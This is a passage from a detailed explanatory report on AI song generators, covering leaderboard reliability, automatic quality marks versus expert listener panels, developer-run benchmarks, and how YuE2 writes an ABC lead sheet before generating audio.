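### Which of these problems could affect the song ranking

Private testing could happen in music too. The music methodology has no rule about how many unreleased versions a company may test, or whether Artificial Analysis publishes all the results. The firm says on its image page that it tests some models before they're publicly available. There's no evidence that Timedomain or Suno tested several versions privately and released the one that scored best, and if both did, the effects on the lead would partly cancel out. A public count of the versions each company tested would remove the doubt.

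LMArena relies on a steady flow of new votes to correct for luck in earlier ones. That correction may also be weaker here. If Artificial Analysis mostly stops collecting votes once a model has about 3,000, any luck in those votes will stay in the rating.

Singh and colleagues also found that some companies got far more data from Chatbot Arena than others. They estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download, shared 29.7%. Having more of this data could help a company train its models for the test. When the researchers raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related set of questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that a language model had judged those answers, so the experiment didn't show what human voters would prefer.

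A music company gets less data to train on. Artificial Analysis has to send its requests to the company's servers to get the songs, so a company that recognized the requests could save them and train its model on them. But Artificial Analysis needs only one song per request, so the company would receive far fewer requests than it would from a stream of new questions from the public. The company also can't tell from the requests alone which songs the evaluators preferred.

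Uneven treatment of models looks like a minor problem in the vocal ranking. On their busiest days, some OpenAI and Google models appeared in 34% of Chatbot Arena's comparisons, while models from Reka, a small company, never exceeded 3.3%. Singh and colleagues also found that LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, had almost stopped showing 205 models without notice, although it had officially retired only 47. Such removals make ratings less reliable if the remaining models then face different questions and opponents. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and it agreed to mark retired models clearly.

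The 13 song generators in the early November ranking all had similar numbers of votes. ACE Music v1 is the exception because it entered later. If the requests or evaluators changed around that time, its votes may not be fully comparable with those for Suno v6.

The secrecy around the firm's evaluators also limits what outsiders can check. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on the risks of private testing, calls organizations "private evaluators" if they hide any part of how they assess models. The paper counts Chatbot Arena as one, despite its public votes. Artificial Analysis also fits this definition.

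### What an open ranking could add

*Music Arena*, an academic project whose developers include researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, Sony AI and LMArena, has published its software and planned to publish its votes. Outsiders could use those votes to check several of these points. Each voter has an anonymous code that stays the same across visits, so anyone with the data could check whether a few people cast most of the votes and, if so, widen the confidence intervals.

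The site requires only four seconds of listening before a vote, even less than Artificial Analysis does. But it also records which parts of each song a visitor played, so researchers could discard the hasty votes and see whether the order changes.

Visitors can also call a pair a tie or reject both songs. Artificial Analysis describes only a choice of which song the evaluator prefers, so a 52.3% win rate could mean different things. Listeners might have strong opinions that split almost evenly, in which case a user has good reason to try both products. Or they might hear no difference in 95% of pairs and guess, while ACE Music v1 wins nearly all the rest, in which case it hardly matters which product a user chooses.

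An open ranking has its own biases. The developers expected their visitors to be disproportionately American and enthusiastic about AI, and people who write their own requests may favour the genres they already like. When the developers published the paper in 2025, they had too few votes for a ranking. Among other systems, they supported ACE-Step, an earlier open model from ACE Studio, but nothing from Suno, so the project couldn't yet compare the two companies.

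## Automatic marks and expert listeners in other tests of song quality

The vocal ranking depends on one firm's evaluators and one set of requests, so other tests might rank the same song generators differently. The main tests published in 2026 predate ACE Music v1's entry into the ranking and didn't include it. Together they covered Suno v6, several older Suno models, and two models from people with ties to Timedomain (YuE2 and ACE-Step 1.5). A panel of expert listeners rated Suno v6 highest, much as Artificial Analysis's evaluators had before ACE Music v1 arrived, but a program that marks songs automatically put it below three older Suno models.

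### How a program marks a song

Three widely used automatic marks are produced the same way. Researchers have people mark a large collection of recordings, then train a program to predict those marks from the sound. The program can then mark thousands of new songs without a listener. Its marks reflect the tastes of the people whose marks it was trained on, and they are most reliable for music similar to the recordings those people heard.

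Tjandra, Wu and colleagues (2025, *Meta Audiobox Aesthetics*) had 158 people mark about 97,000 short clips from 1 to 10 for AudioBox. A third of the clips were music and the rest were speech and sound effects. One of the four marks is production quality, which covers clarity, fidelity, dynamics, the balance of frequencies and the placement of sounds in space. AudioBox cuts a song into 10-second pieces, marks each one and averages the results, so it can't detect a second verse that wanders away from the first. It also reduces every recording to one channel at 16,000 samples per second. This removes the stereo image and everything above 8,000 hertz, so AudioBox has to rate the placement of sounds without stereo.

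Tjandra and colleagues trained AudioBox without any computer-generated audio. On 500 music clips, most of them generated, its marks for production quality correlated at 0.59 with those of trained listeners (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). The correlation with the listeners' marks for overall quality was 0.46. *DiffRhythm+* (2025), a paper on another song generator, reports that songs from several models scored higher than real recordings on some AudioBox marks, which suggests that AudioBox overrates generated music. In *Do Music Generative Models Understand Musical Qualities?* (2026), signals from inside a music model predicted listeners' marks better than any of AudioBox's four marks did.

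Yao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *SongEval*, had 16 people with formal musical training mark 2,399 full-length songs. Four people marked each song from 1 to 5 on coherence, memorability, the naturalness of the singer's breathing and phrasing, the clarity of the structure, and overall musicality. The songs came mostly from five generators, all from 2025 or earlier.

*SongBench* (Wu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) is newer and more detailed. It uses 11,717 songs, most of them from Suno v4, v4.5 and v5. The researchers tested 29 candidate judges with musical backgrounds and kept the ten who best matched a group of senior experts and could tell good models from weak ones. At least three judges marked each song from 1 to 10 on vocals, instruments, melody, structure, arrangement, mixing and musicality. The scoring program learns to predict these seven marks from the output of MuQ, a model already trained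 to represent music as numbers.

On songs from models outside the training set, SongBench's musicality mark correlated at 0.84 with the experts' marks, against 0.70 for SongEval's. Given one song from Suno and one from LeVo, a weaker open model, SongBench agreed with the experts about 86% of the time and SongEval 82%. The top of a ranking depends on closer comparisons, and when both songs came from Suno, agreement fell to 62% for SongBench and 55% for SongEval, against 50% by chance.

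Phoneme error rate measures only whether the words come out right. A speech-recognition program transcribes the singing, and a second program breaks the transcript and the lyrics into phonemes, the individual sounds of speech. The formula is:

Phoneme error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of wrong sounds, D the number missing, I the number added, and N the number of sounds in the lyrics. If the lyrics say "cold rain" and the transcript says "gold rain", one of seven sounds is wrong and the rate is 14%. For Chinese, M-A-P compared syllables with their tones, so a wrong tone counts as an error. A song with a low rate can still be bad, and a rate may be high only because the recognition program is less accurate when the singer growls or the band is loud.

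### The WildSongBench results

M-A-P used all these marks in September 2026 to compare YuE2 with 15 other systems. Its test, WildSongBench, consists of 192 requests from real users, 94 labelled Chinese and 98 English. The requests cover 15 genre groups. They come with lyrics, unlike those in the vocal ranking, so WildSongBench better matches the needs of a songwriter who already has words.

Each model made two songs per request, and M-A-P kept the one with fewer errors in the lyrics. This imitates services that give the user two songs to choose from. M-A-P also entered YuE2 a second time, with eight songs per request. M-A-P chose among the eight mainly by SongBench's musicality mark, then by how well the song followed the request, and then by the lyrics. The second entry's SongBench marks are therefore partly a result of the selection.

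| Model | SongBench average (1–10) | SongEval average (1–5) | AudioBox production quality (1–10) | Phoneme error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuE2, best of eight | 6.96 | 4.30 | 8.27 | 9.8% |
| Mureka 9 | 6.94 | 4.41 | 8.02 | 11.7% |
| Suno v5 | 6.87 | 4.36 | 8.17 | 8.1% |
| YuE2 | 6.73 | 4.26 | 8.26 | 8.4% |
| Suno v6 | 6.56 | 4.31 | 8.13 | 7.6% |
| ACE-Step 1.5 | 6.01 | 3.85 | 8.05 | 7.5% |

No entry leads in all four columns. Mureka 9 leads these six entries on SongEval but has the lowest production quality and the most errors in its lyrics. ACE-Step 1.5 has the clearest words and the worst marks for the song as a whole.

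The error rates also weren't all measured the same way. For YuE2, Suno v6 and the models with public weights, M-A-P transcribed each song four times and kept the best result, to reduce the effect of recognition mistakes. It didn't do this for Suno v5 or Mureka 9, so Suno v6's slightly lower error rate than v5's may come from the extra attempts.

The strangest result is that Suno v6 had a lower SongBench average than all three of its predecessors, including v4.5 (6.70) and v5.5 (6.72), which the table leaves out. If SongBench's scores are accurate, Suno's flagship has been getting worse since v5.

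### What the expert panel preferred

M-A-P also paid 62 people with conservatory training or a background in audio AI research to compare songs generated from the same requests. They heard the songs in random order, without knowing which model had made each one. They had to listen to at least 30 seconds of each song, three times the minimum in the vocal ranking, and could call a tie or decline to judge.

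Every batch of 32 questions contained five hidden checks. Some played the same recording twice, so the only correct answer was a tie. Others repeated an earlier pair in reverse order, and the listener had to choose the same song again. M-A-P rejected any batch with more than one failed check.

Of the panel's 3,602 usable comparisons, 2,545 were between YuE2 and commercial models. The rest tested YuE2's design, including whether planning a song as a written score improves the result. M-A-P collected another 837 comparisons from volunteers online but left them out of its main results.

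The table gives the panel's overall preferences between YuE2's best-of-eight songs and those of each commercial model. The last column shows the rating gap in points, calculated from the win rate by reversing the formula that converts rating gaps to win rates. Ties count as half a win for each side.

| Opponent | SongBench average | Preferred YuE2 | Tie | Preferred opponent | Opponent's lead in points |
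|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suno v4.5 | 6.70 | 57.3% | 12.2% | 30.5% | −95 |
| Suno v5 | 6.87 | 40.4% | 19.7% | 39.9% | −2 |
| Mureka 9 | 6.94 | 41.1% | 15.8% | 43.1% | 7 |
| Suno v6-wild | 6.42 | 39.9% | 15.1% | 45.0% | 18 |
| Suno v5.5 | 6.72 | 35.9% | 16.6% | 47.5% | 40 |
| Suno v6 | 6.56 | 31.6% | 9.1% | 59.3% | 99 |

Suno v6 won nearly twice as many comparisons as it lost. Counting each tie as half a win, it won 63.9% of the comparisons, which corresponds to a lead of about 99 points. That is six times ACE Music v1's lead over Suno v6 in the vocal ranking. The margin of error is wide because there were only 209 judgments. M-A-P's 95% confidence interval translates to a lead of about 40 to 164 points.

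These points aren't on the same scale as Artificial Analysis's. Its evaluators may have no musical training, they hear songs with different lyrics, and each model gets one attempt per request, so subtracting 99 from Suno v6's 1144 points wouldn't give a reliable rating for YuE2.

It is somewhat safer to compare the gap between two models that both faced the same opponent. Suno v6 leads Mureka 9 by about 92 points in the experts' choices, and it leads Mureka V9, apparently the same model, by 81 points in the vocal ranking. The margins of error are wide, so the two gaps are this close partly by luck. But two groups of listeners with different requests and rules agreed that Suno v6 was clearly better.

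Votes by the same person or on the same song tend to agree. M-A-P allowed for this in the panel's confidence intervals, but Artificial Analysis doesn't in its own. Across the six comparisons in the table, M-A-P's intervals are on average about 15% wider than if every vote were independent. A similar correction would widen the vocal ranking's ±18 points to about ±21.

### Why Suno v6 got low marks and won anyway

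The experts ranked the four main Suno models in the order of their release, with v6 strongest and v4.5 weakest. SongBench ranked v5 first and v6 last. Across all six opponents, SongBench's order correlates slightly negatively with the experts' order (−0.37), and SongEval's correlates more negatively (−0.66). Six models are too few to show that the marks are misleading in general, but neither set of marks would have helped someone choose among these six.

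SongBench's marks differ most clearly from the experts' judgments on musicality, which SongBench should be able to measure. Its musicality mark was 6.27 for YuE2 and 5.66 for Suno v6. When the experts were asked specifically about musicality, they favored Suno v6 by 126 preferences to 62, an even better result for Suno v6 than in overall preference. Overall preference also includes sound quality and how well the song fits the request, but those factors cannot be the whole explanation for the disagreement.

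A likelier explanation is that Suno v6 doesn't sound like the songs SongBench was trained on. Those included thousands from v4, v4.5 and v5, but none from v6, which Suno trained on different music. Researchers know that unfamiliar generators are a problem for these programs. *The ICASSP 2026 Automatic Song Aesthetics Evaluation Challenge* (2026), a contest to predict experts' marks, had a test set labelled "Hard" that included songs from six generators missing from the training data.

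Choosing songs by their marks also raised YuE2's marks without making its songs much more popular with the experts. Picking the best of eight songs raised the musicality mark by 0.36, but YuE2's average share of the experts' overall preferences against the six commercial models rose only from 48.0% to 48.4%. If the mark tracked what experts like, that share should have risen more.

AudioBox's marks matched the experts' preferences more closely, perhaps because clean sound is easier to measure than a good tune. It gave YuE2 higher production-quality marks than every commercial model, and the experts preferred the sound of YuE2's best-of-eight songs to that of five of the six. Suno v6 was again the exception, with the experts almost evenly split.

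The public page for the model, M-A-P's *YuE2 · Frontier Music with Symbolic Planning* (2026), describes YuE2's quality as "competitive with Suno v5/v6" and cites the SongBench averages. That description is fair for v5, which the experts judged level with YuE2, but not for v6, whose songs they preferred by a wide margin.

Researchers with no song generator to promote have found similar problems. In *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies*, Grötschla, Solak and colleagues (2025) made 6,000 songs with 12 models and collected 15,000 comparisons from 2,500 people. They tested several automatic marks, including Fréchet Audio Distance, which measures how closely a batch of generated music resembles a batch of real music. According to *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* (2026), which reviews the study, this mark followed listeners' preferences only when the researchers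 used certain programs to describe the sound. Even then, it could rank individual models very differently than listeners did. Repeating such studies for every new model is expensive, as *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) points out, so developers keep using automatic marks.

### ACE-Step 1.5 against Suno v5

Nine months before ACE Music v1's win, ACE Studio reported beating a Suno flagship on an automatic mark. *ACE-Step 1.5* (Gong, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested an open model that ACE Studio developed with the company StepFun. The model equalled Suno v5 on one of SongEval's five marks and beat it on the other four. It averaged 4.67 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.65 for Suno v5.

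| Mark | ACE-Step 1.5 | Suno v5 |
|---|---|---|
| SongEval, average of five | 4.67 | 4.65 |
| AudioBox production quality | 8.35 | 8.29 |
| AudioBox content usefulness | 8.09 | 7.87 |
| AudioBox content enjoyment | 7.42 | 7.69 |
| AudioBox production complexity | 6.47 | 6.51 |
| Match to the requested style | 39.1 | 46.8 |
| Match to the lyrics | 26.3 | 34.2 |

Suno v5 was well ahead on following the style and lyrics. ACE Studio's own programs gave those two marks, so any bias toward the company's model was too small to hide Suno's lead. Suno also led on content enjoyment, the AudioBox mark meant to capture how much people like a recording.

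Gong and colleagues also ran a blind comparison with human listeners, in which ACE-Step 1.5 finished between Suno v4.5 and v5, so people preferred the model that SongEval had placed second. The report doesn't give the number of votes or a margin of error, and StepFun, which co-led the project, organized the listening. That placement is also vague, since M-A-P's experts put the two Suno models about 93 points apart.

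The SongEval win was not repeated in two other tests. Wu and colleagues measured averages of 4.11 for ACE-Step 1.5 and 4.44 for Suno v5, and the averages on WildSongBench were 3.85 and 4.36. The requests may explain part of the difference. Gong and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write detailed, structured requests, and an earlier Gemini model had written many of the descriptions used to prepare ACE-Step's training data. WildSongBench uses requests typed by real people, which are often less orderly. The settings could matter too, because ACE-Step 1.5 comes in several versions.

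### Tests that developers run themselves

Gong and colleagues tested their own model, and so did M-A-P. 量子位 was right to be wary of such results, because a developer chooses the requests, the rival versions and their settings, the number of attempts, and the marks that go in the headline. Even an honest team naturally spends more time getting good results from its own model than from a competitor's.

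A developer can also train a model on the test. HeartMuLa's developers used SongEval to select training songs for their open song generator and to teach it which of two songs was better. In M-A-P's comparison, HeartMuLa had the highest SongEval average, 4.55, but scored 6.25 on SongBench, below every Suno model. M-A-P flagged this in its results.

The *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026) again ranks the developer's own model first, with higher AudioBox marks for enjoyment, usefulness and production quality than Suno v5.5, Suno v5, Mureka V9 or MiniMax Music 3. In blind votes on Artificial Analysis's instrumental list that same month, the model was fifth, 58 points behind Suno V5.5. Both results can be right because the report tested songs with lyrics, but the blind votes don't show that the model leads the field.

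M-A-P had good reason to want YuE2 to beat Suno v6, so its test is more convincing for reporting that YuE2 clearly lost. M-A-P is less independent of ACE Music v1. DoNews names Ruibin Yuan, lead author of the YuE2 paper and a co-author of SongEval, as ACE's chief scientist. Guo Jing, Timedomain's chief executive, is also among the YuE2 paper's contributors. These ties make it hard to dismiss Suno's good result as a rival's bias, but they would matter if the same team reported a win for ACE Music v1.

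M-A-P has published WildSongBench's requests and scoring code, so an outside group could test ACE Music v1 and Suno v6 on the same requests with its own listeners. The group would need a much larger panel than M-A-P's. With about 200 judgments per pair, M-A-P's margins of error were 6 to 9 percentage points, too wide to detect a lead as small as ACE Music's.

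## How a model can write the score before it makes the sound

ACE Music v1 may owe part of its success to the editable score it generates before the audio. ACE calls this method "Symbolic CoT", according to 量子位. CoT is short for chain of thought, the intermediate steps a chatbot writes before its answer. For a song, those steps are notes, beats and chords.

Models that generate audio directly also produce melodies and chords, but these exist only as patterns in the models' internal numbers and later in the finished recording.

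### What ACE has disclosed about v1

The public description of v1's design is only a few sentences in the press. They don't give the notation, the model's size or the training data, or mention any test of whether the score improves the songs. ACE doesn't appear to have published a technical report on v1. DoNews also describes Symbolic CoT, but in nearly the same words 量子位 had used three days earlier, so it adds little confirmation.

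ACE was more open about its earlier model, ACE-Step 1.5. Gong and colleagues explain that they had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro annotate 5 million audio samples, then used the results to train their own annotation programs.

The most concrete evidence about v1 is a company demonstration. 量子位 reports that ACE's team asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for a medley of Chinese pop classics from around 2000. Claude researched eight songs, picked their choruses, gave them a common tempo and key, and wrote an 88-bar score. It then had ACE Music turn the score into a five-minute recording. This suggests that ACE Music can perform a score it receives, but it doesn't show how good v1's own scores are, since Claude wrote this one.

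The method has precedents, so 量子位 is too generous in calling it original to ACE. In its review of earlier work, M-A-P cites Seed-Music, a proprietary system from 2024 that turned lead sheets (short scores with the melody and chord names) into songs. ACE-Step 1.5 also produced a plan before the sound, but it covered only tempo, key, duration and structure, not notes. M-A-P presented YuE2, which writes a full lead sheet, two months before ACE Music v1 entered the vocal ranking.

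YuE2 is the best-documented example of the method, and its lead author, Ruibin Yuan, is also ACE's chief scientist. YuE2 and ACE also use similar terms. In M-A-P's *YuE2-3B*, the model's download page, the setting that turns planning on and off is named "cot". But no source says that ACE Music v1 is YuE2 or shares any parts with it, so the details below apply only to YuE2.

### From ten notes to 960,000 samples

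YuE2's first step is to write a lead sheet in ABC notation. This is an invented four-bar example:

```
X:1
M:4/4
L:1/8
Q:1/4=96
K:G
"G" G2 A2 B2 d2 | "Em" B4 z4 | "C" c2 B2 A2 G2 | "D" A6 z2 |
```

The first line numbers the tune. The next four lines set the metre (four beats to a bar), the basic note length (an eighth note, or half a beat), the tempo (96 beats per minute) and the key (G major). In the music, the names in quotation marks are chords and the other letters are pitches, with lower-case letters for the higher octave. A number after a letter multiplies the basic length, so G2 lasts one beat and A6 lasts three. A z is a rest, and vertical lines separate the bars. YuE2's scores also label the sections of the song and keep the vocal melody separate from the instrumental one.

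At this tempo, the fragment lasts ten seconds. The table shows how much data each of YuE2's four steps produces for those ten seconds.

| Step | Form | Amount in ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Written score | ABC text | 10 notes and 4 chords |
| Music tokens | 25 codes per second | 250 codes |
| Continuous sound data | 25 sets of 64 numbers per second | 16,000 numbers |
| Finished audio | 48,000 samples per second in each of two channels | 960,000 samples |

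Each music token is one of 32,768 possible codes and describes 40 milliseconds of music. M-A-P trained the program that assigns the codes so that they keep information about the sung words, the pitches and the mix of frequencies. The tokens can therefore carry details that are awkward to write on a lead sheet, such as a singer sliding up to a note.

The codes still lose a lot of information. In one test, a classifier identified a recording's genre correctly 84% of the time from the program's internal data just before the program picked a code, but only 66% of the time afterwards. The third step adds finer detail with numbers that can take any value, and a separate decoder then turns those numbers into 48 kHz stereo sound.

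The paper summarizes the first three steps in one formula:

p(s, c, z | y) = p(s, c | y) × p(z | y, s, c)

Here y is the request and lyrics, s is the score, c is the music tokens and z is the continuous sound data. The vertical line means "given". The probability of a whole song given the request is the probability of its score and tokens given the request, multiplied by the probability of its sound data given the request, score and tokens. The first factor splits the same way, into p(s | y) × p(c | y, s), because YuE2 finishes the score before starting the tokens.

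These equations hold for any three quantities. YuE2 is distinctive because s is a text people can read, and because the model generates it first.

YuE2 generates the score and the tokens one symbol at a time, as a chatbot generates text, and each symbol depends on the ones before it. It generates the sound data for the whole song at once, with a method called flow matching. During training, the researchers mix the data from a real song, z₀, with random noise, ε:

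z_t = (1 − t) × z₀ + t × ε

The mixture is the clean song when t is 0 and pure noise when t is 1. The model learns to predict ε − z₀, the direction from the song to the noise. To make a new song, it starts from pure noise and takes small steps in the opposite direction.

YuE2 finishes the score before it generates the sound data, so the sound data can depend on every part of the score, including bars that come later in the song. But YuE2 can't revise the score based on the sound within a single run, as a songwriter might rewrite a chorus after hearing that it doesn't work.

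One network of about 3.6 billion parameters handles all three steps. Many other song generators use two networks, one for tokens and one for sound, so M-A-P built a two-network version for comparison. When both versions used planning, expert listeners preferred the single network in 53.4% of judgements and the two-network version in 35.6%. Without planning, the single network's lead shrank to 44% against 39%, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

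### Where the training scores came from

M-A-P trained YuE2 on about 346,000 hours of music, most of it synthetic or released under CC0, a licence that gives up copyright. To learn to write a score before the sound, the model needed a score for each recording. Ordinary recordings don't come with one, so M-A-P used SheetSage2, a program that transcribes a whole song into a lead sheet.

SheetSage2 also needed training examples, so the researchers started with music that was at least partly labeled. People had annotated some of it, and some was synthesized from MIDI files, which specify the notes. Many of the annotated collections covered only one or two features, such as chords or beats. The researchers trained a first program on whatever labels each collection had and didn't penalize it for features that nobody had annotated.

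This first program then transcribed about 441,000 real recordings, or 28,400 hours of music. In this stage, M-A-P trained SheetSage2 only on those automatic transcriptions. SheetSage2 still did better than the first program on 10 of 15 measures. Random mistakes in the transcriptions may have partly cancelled out over so many songs, but the programs' different designs may also explain the improvement.

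Finally, SheetSage2 transcribed the music for YuE2. Each training example then had four matching parts: the text with the lyrics, the score, the tokens and the sound data.

The transcriptions contain many errors. M-A-P scored SheetSage2's transcriptions of sung melodies with F1, which drops when the program misses real notes or adds false ones. With octave errors ignored, SheetSage2 reached 82.5% on 100 pop songs but only 67.1% on 200 rock recordings. For chords, it reached 90% on music from a rhythm game and 64.5% on jazz. YuE2 has therefore learned to write scores from lead sheets that are fairly accurate for pop but much less accurate for jazz and rock.

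The errors matter less than they would in a songbook. A wrong chord name in one training example doesn't stop the model from learning how that chord usually sounds if most of the other examples are right. Consistent errors are more harmful, because the model would learn them as if they were correct.

### The test of planning

M-A-P trained YuE2 to work with or without a score, so it could compare the two methods using the same model. It tested both on WildSongBench's 192 requests with the same decoder, and again kept whichever of two songs had fewer errors in its lyrics.

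Members of M-A-P's expert panel then compared the planned and unplanned songs blind. In a separate test under the same conditions, four listeners from the panel judged the melody and chords of 100 pairs, with two listeners for each pair.

| Criterion | Preferred planning | Tie | Preferred no planning | Judgements | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 49.3% | 16.1% | 34.6% | 211 | 0.007 |
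| Musicality | 45.0% | 25.6% | 29.4% | 211 | 0.014 |
| Audio quality | 41.4% | 31.4% | 27.1% | 210 | 0.023 |
| Accompaniment | 42.5% | 26.9% | 30.7% | 212 | 0.036 |
| Match to the request | 37.0% | 37.0% | 26.1% | 211 | 0.073 |
| Vocals | 41.4% | 27.1% | 31.4% | 210 | 0.093 |
| Melody | 44.0% | 26.5% | 29.5% | 200 | not reported |
| Chord progression | 39.0% | 40.0% | 21.0% | 200 | not reported |

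The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if planning made no difference. For overall quality, it is about 7 in 1,000. M-A-P's calculation, like its confidence intervals, allows for related votes. It does not allow for testing several criteria, which makes a low p-value more likely to occur by chance. With a strict correction for six criteria, p would have to be below 0.0083, and only overall quality passes. But all eight criteria favour planning, so the evidence for some benefit is good.

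With ties counted as half a win, planning won 57.3% of the comparisons, which equals about 51 points on the vocal ranking's scale (95% confidence interval about 15 to 89). A benefit that large would more than explain ACE Music v1's 16-point lead over Suno v6. But ACE hasn't published a similar test of v1, so it's unknown how much of its lead comes from planning. Planning also isn't enough to put a model on top, since the same panel clearly preferred Suno v6 to YuE2 with planning.

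M-A-P also tested a plan with the melody but no chords. The panel preferred this chordless plan to no plan by 45% to 37%, and the full plan to the chordless one by 44% to 39%. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance. Chords probably add something, but the test was too small to show how much.

The paper illustrates the benefit with two songs made from the same request. In the planned song, the verse varies a pattern of two low notes and two high ones, and the chorus brings the pattern back an octave higher. The unplanned verse repeats the notes B, D, E, E four times. The example shows how planning could make a song more memorable, but M-A-P picked it, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

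YuE2 spent only a quarter of its training on generating from tokens without a score, which weakens the comparison in a way that more listeners wouldn't fix. A model that spent all its training on going straight to sound might do better than YuE2 does with planning switched off. The test shows that YuE2 is better with its score than without it, but not that a company starting from scratch should build a model that plans.

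Planning also takes extra computation. On a high-end gaming graphics card, M-A-P measured an average of 71 seconds to generate a song with a full plan and 58 seconds without one. This is partly because the planned songs were longer, at 215 seconds against 197. Per second of music, generation with a plan took about 12% longer. The extra steps may help partly because they give the model more computation, regardless of what the symbols mean. Replacing the score with equally long text about something else could test this, but M-A-P didn't report such a control.

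### How closely the sound follows the score

A score is useful to a musician only if the recording matches it. To check this, M-A-P had YuE2 write two scores for each of the 192 requests and make a recording from each score. SheetSage2 then transcribed the recordings, music experts corrected the transcriptions, and the researchers compared them with the original scores.

For melody and chords, they used this formula:

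Similarity = 1 − D / max(R, P)

R is the number of notes or chords in the score and P is the number in the transcription. D is the smallest number of additions, deletions and replacements that turns the score into the transcription. The invented fragment above has ten notes. If the singer got only one wrong, D would be 1 and the similarity would be 0.9.

Two songs from the same request may resemble each other just because they share lyrics and a style. So the researchers also compared each score with the recording made from the other score for that request, and with a recording made without a score.

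| Feature | Its own recording | Recording from the other score | Recording without a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melody | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Chords | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Vocal rhythm | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Same key | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Tempo within 8% | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Order and content of sections | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

A melody similarity of 0.95 means roughly one note in 19 was wrong, missing or extra. The large drop in the other two columns shows that the recording followed that particular score. Vocal rhythm is weaker evidence. Even the wrong recording reaches 0.61, probably because the same lyrics tend to produce similar rhythms.

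The sections match less well than the notes. When the researchers checked where each section began, they got 0.87 if they could shift the whole song by a fixed amount, but 0.54 if they couldn't. Part of that gap comes from SheetSage2 starting its count on a different beat, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the verses and choruses start in the wrong place.

Using SheetSage2 for this test is a little circular, because it also produced the scores YuE2 learned from. If SheetSage2 consistently makes the same transcription error, YuE2 would learn to produce sounds that lead to that error, and the match would look better than it is. The experts' corrections should remove much of this problem, but they can't add features that the notation leaves out, so the test doesn't measure those features.

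YuE2 writes its ABC text without any check on the grammar, and 4 of the 384 scores (about 1%) broke off early. This is a minor nuisance for someone who generates two songs at a time.

### What a lead sheet leaves out

The ten-note fragment gives the pitch and length of each note, but it could still be a lullaby or a stadium anthem. It has no drum part or bass line, and it doesn't specify the singer's voice, the instruments, or how loud anything is. It also leaves out phrasing, such as where the singer breathes or comes in slightly late for effect, and production, including the reverb, the balance between voice and band, and the position of each sound between left and right.

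YuE2 fills in all of this in the later steps. The lead sheet may contain most of what listeners remember from a ballad, but a funk song depends much more on the drums and bass, so a readable score gives a funk musician less control over what matters most.

The expert panel's results fit this only partly. Planning affected vocals less than musicality, which is expected if a lead sheet contains little information about the voice. But it also improved audio quality, which the score doesn't describe. Perhaps settling the notes first makes the later steps easier. Listeners who liked the tune may also have rated the sound more generously.

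A lead sheet can influence a recording's style more than its contents suggest. *Music Circuit* (Yu, Ma and Xia, 2026) examines how YuE2 turns a requested style into sound. The researchers generated songs from the same lyrics in five styles (pop, metal, funk, blues and country), removing the style description from one step at a time. A program then measured how well each recording matched its intended style. About three quarters of the style description's effect came from the step that writes the score.

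This is plausible if the later steps follow the notes. A slow tune over blues chords suggests a blues band even if nobody asks for one. But the five styles are very different, and the researchers kept only lyrics for which all five versions had passed an automatic style check. The score might matter less for telling two kinds of electronic dance music apart, where the notes can be nearly identical. Xia also contributed to YuE2, so the study isn't fully independent.

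### Whether planning favours conventional songs

A model that must write a score before it makes the sound might avoid music that is hard to notate. This is conjecture, since neither M-A-P nor ACE has reported testing it, but there is a specific reason to suspect it in YuE2's case.

SheetSage2, which wrote YuE2's training scores, can notate only a limited range of metres, rhythms and keys. M-A-P lists only five metres (2/4, 3/4, 4/4, 3/8 and 6/8), so it can't correctly write down a song in 5/4 or 7/8. It rounds each note's position to the nearest quarter of a beat, which distorts triplets and swung rhythms, and it recognizes only major and minor keys. ABC notation allows far more, and a user could write a score in 7/8 by hand, but YuE2 has had no correctly labelled examples to learn from.

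The score is likely to work less well for styles such as math rock, which is built on irregular metres, and for music from traditions that use other scales. For jazz, the chords are also less accurate. The later steps could restore some of what the score loses, because YuE2 learned its tokens and sound data directly from the recordings. For example, it might sing evenly written notes with a swing.

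A test of cover versions shows that following a score can make a song less musical. M-A-P used SheetSage2 to transcribe 948 existing songs and YuE2 to perform them in new styles. SongBench's automatic musicality rating averaged 5.10 with the full score, 5.49 without the chords and 5.69 with no score. But the versions made without a score were no longer covers. When a program used them to search for other recordings of the same song, its top result was right only 0.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for versions with the full score.

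Those songs had to keep chords written for a different style, whereas YuE2 normally writes a score to suit the request. SongBench's ratings of Suno v6 also differed from the experts', so the benchmark's results deserve some caution. For covers, M-A-P recommends supplying only the melody, which lets the model choose new chords.

Each score resembled the recording made from the other score for the same request slightly more than it resembled the unplanned recording, with chord similarities of 0.25 and 0.19. Planned songs might therefore stay closer to a common pattern. Checking this would also require knowing how much two unplanned songs resemble each other, which M-A-P didn't report.

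For a proper test, researchers could generate several hundred songs with planning and several hundred without, then count the different chord progressions, metres and song structures in each group. People would have to do the counting, or at least check it, because SheetSage2 would transcribe a song in 7/8 in a different metre.

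## Exporting MIDI and editing single notes

A score the model writes before the sound could also help users correct the song afterwards. According to 量子位, ACE Music v1 generates an editable score, but the published descriptions don't establish that users of the ACE Music website can open the score of a finished song, move a single note or export the notes as MIDI. They also don't list the parts a MIDI file would contain, such as the vocals, chords or drums.

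The website's custom mode lets users set the melody and chords before they generate a song. 量子位's reviewer left the lyrics to the AI and described the style only roughly, so the trial doesn't show how closely ACE Music follows a melody. When one of the two songs came out badly, the reviewer could pick the other. Anyone who wants to repair a song in other software needs the paid Creator plan, because the free plan doesn't include downloads.

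### The editing tools in ACE Studio

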